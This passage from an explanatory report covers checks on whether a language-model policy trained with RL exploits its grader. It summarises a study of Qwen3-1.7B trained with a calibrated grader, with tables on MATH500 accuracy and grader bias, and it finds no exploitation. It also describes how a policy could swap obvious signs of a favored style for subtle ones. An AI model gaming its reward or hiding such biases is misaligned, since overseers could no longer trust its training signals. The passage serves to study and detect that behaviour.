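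Once lists and stock openings had become rare, the developer might also conclude that the problem was gone. To check, they could train policies from the same starting point with and without the penalty, and measure both quality and resemblance to several named model families. Without the resemblance measure, a policy that had replaced obvious signs of the favored family with subtle ones could look like a success.

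### Checking a grader on the policy's own answers

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked a grader on the policy's own answers throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on math problems. The grader was a much larger model that did not see the solution. It estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and this probability was the reward. Before training, they calibrated the grader on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and then left it unchanged.

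Agnihotri and Kapoor used an answer key to mark all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during the run. These marks, which didn't affect the reward, showed that the grader's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to fool the grader, the score should have risen relative to accuracy.

They also trained policies with other rewards and tested all of them on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

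| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge with the same base model, without the special training | 75.5% |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

In this case, the policy's gain was real. Its answers also became longer, rising from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056, but this didn't depend on a grader bias toward longer answers. Answers from the policy trained on the answer key lengthened by almost the same amount, to 1,049 tokens.

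The same grader was less reliable on harder problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 training problems that the original policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The grader gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were correct. It had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration didn't carry over to a set where most answers were wrong. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of wrong answers that the grader accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy doesn't seem to have exploited the grader's overconfidence.

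Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the grader, and they trained only one policy with each reward. They also didn't test whether the grader favors the style of its own model family, although the grader and the policy both have Qwen base models. The grader's average score could be close to the truth even if it overrated answers in Qwen's style and underrated others. Researchers could check for this in the same records by comparing the scores of wrong answers that read like Qwen's with the scores of other wrong answers. They could then repeat the comparison for correct answers and at later steps.

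For requests without an answer key, researchers would need experts to rate a sample of the policy's answers from each stage of training, and to provide new ratings whenever the policy's writing changed.
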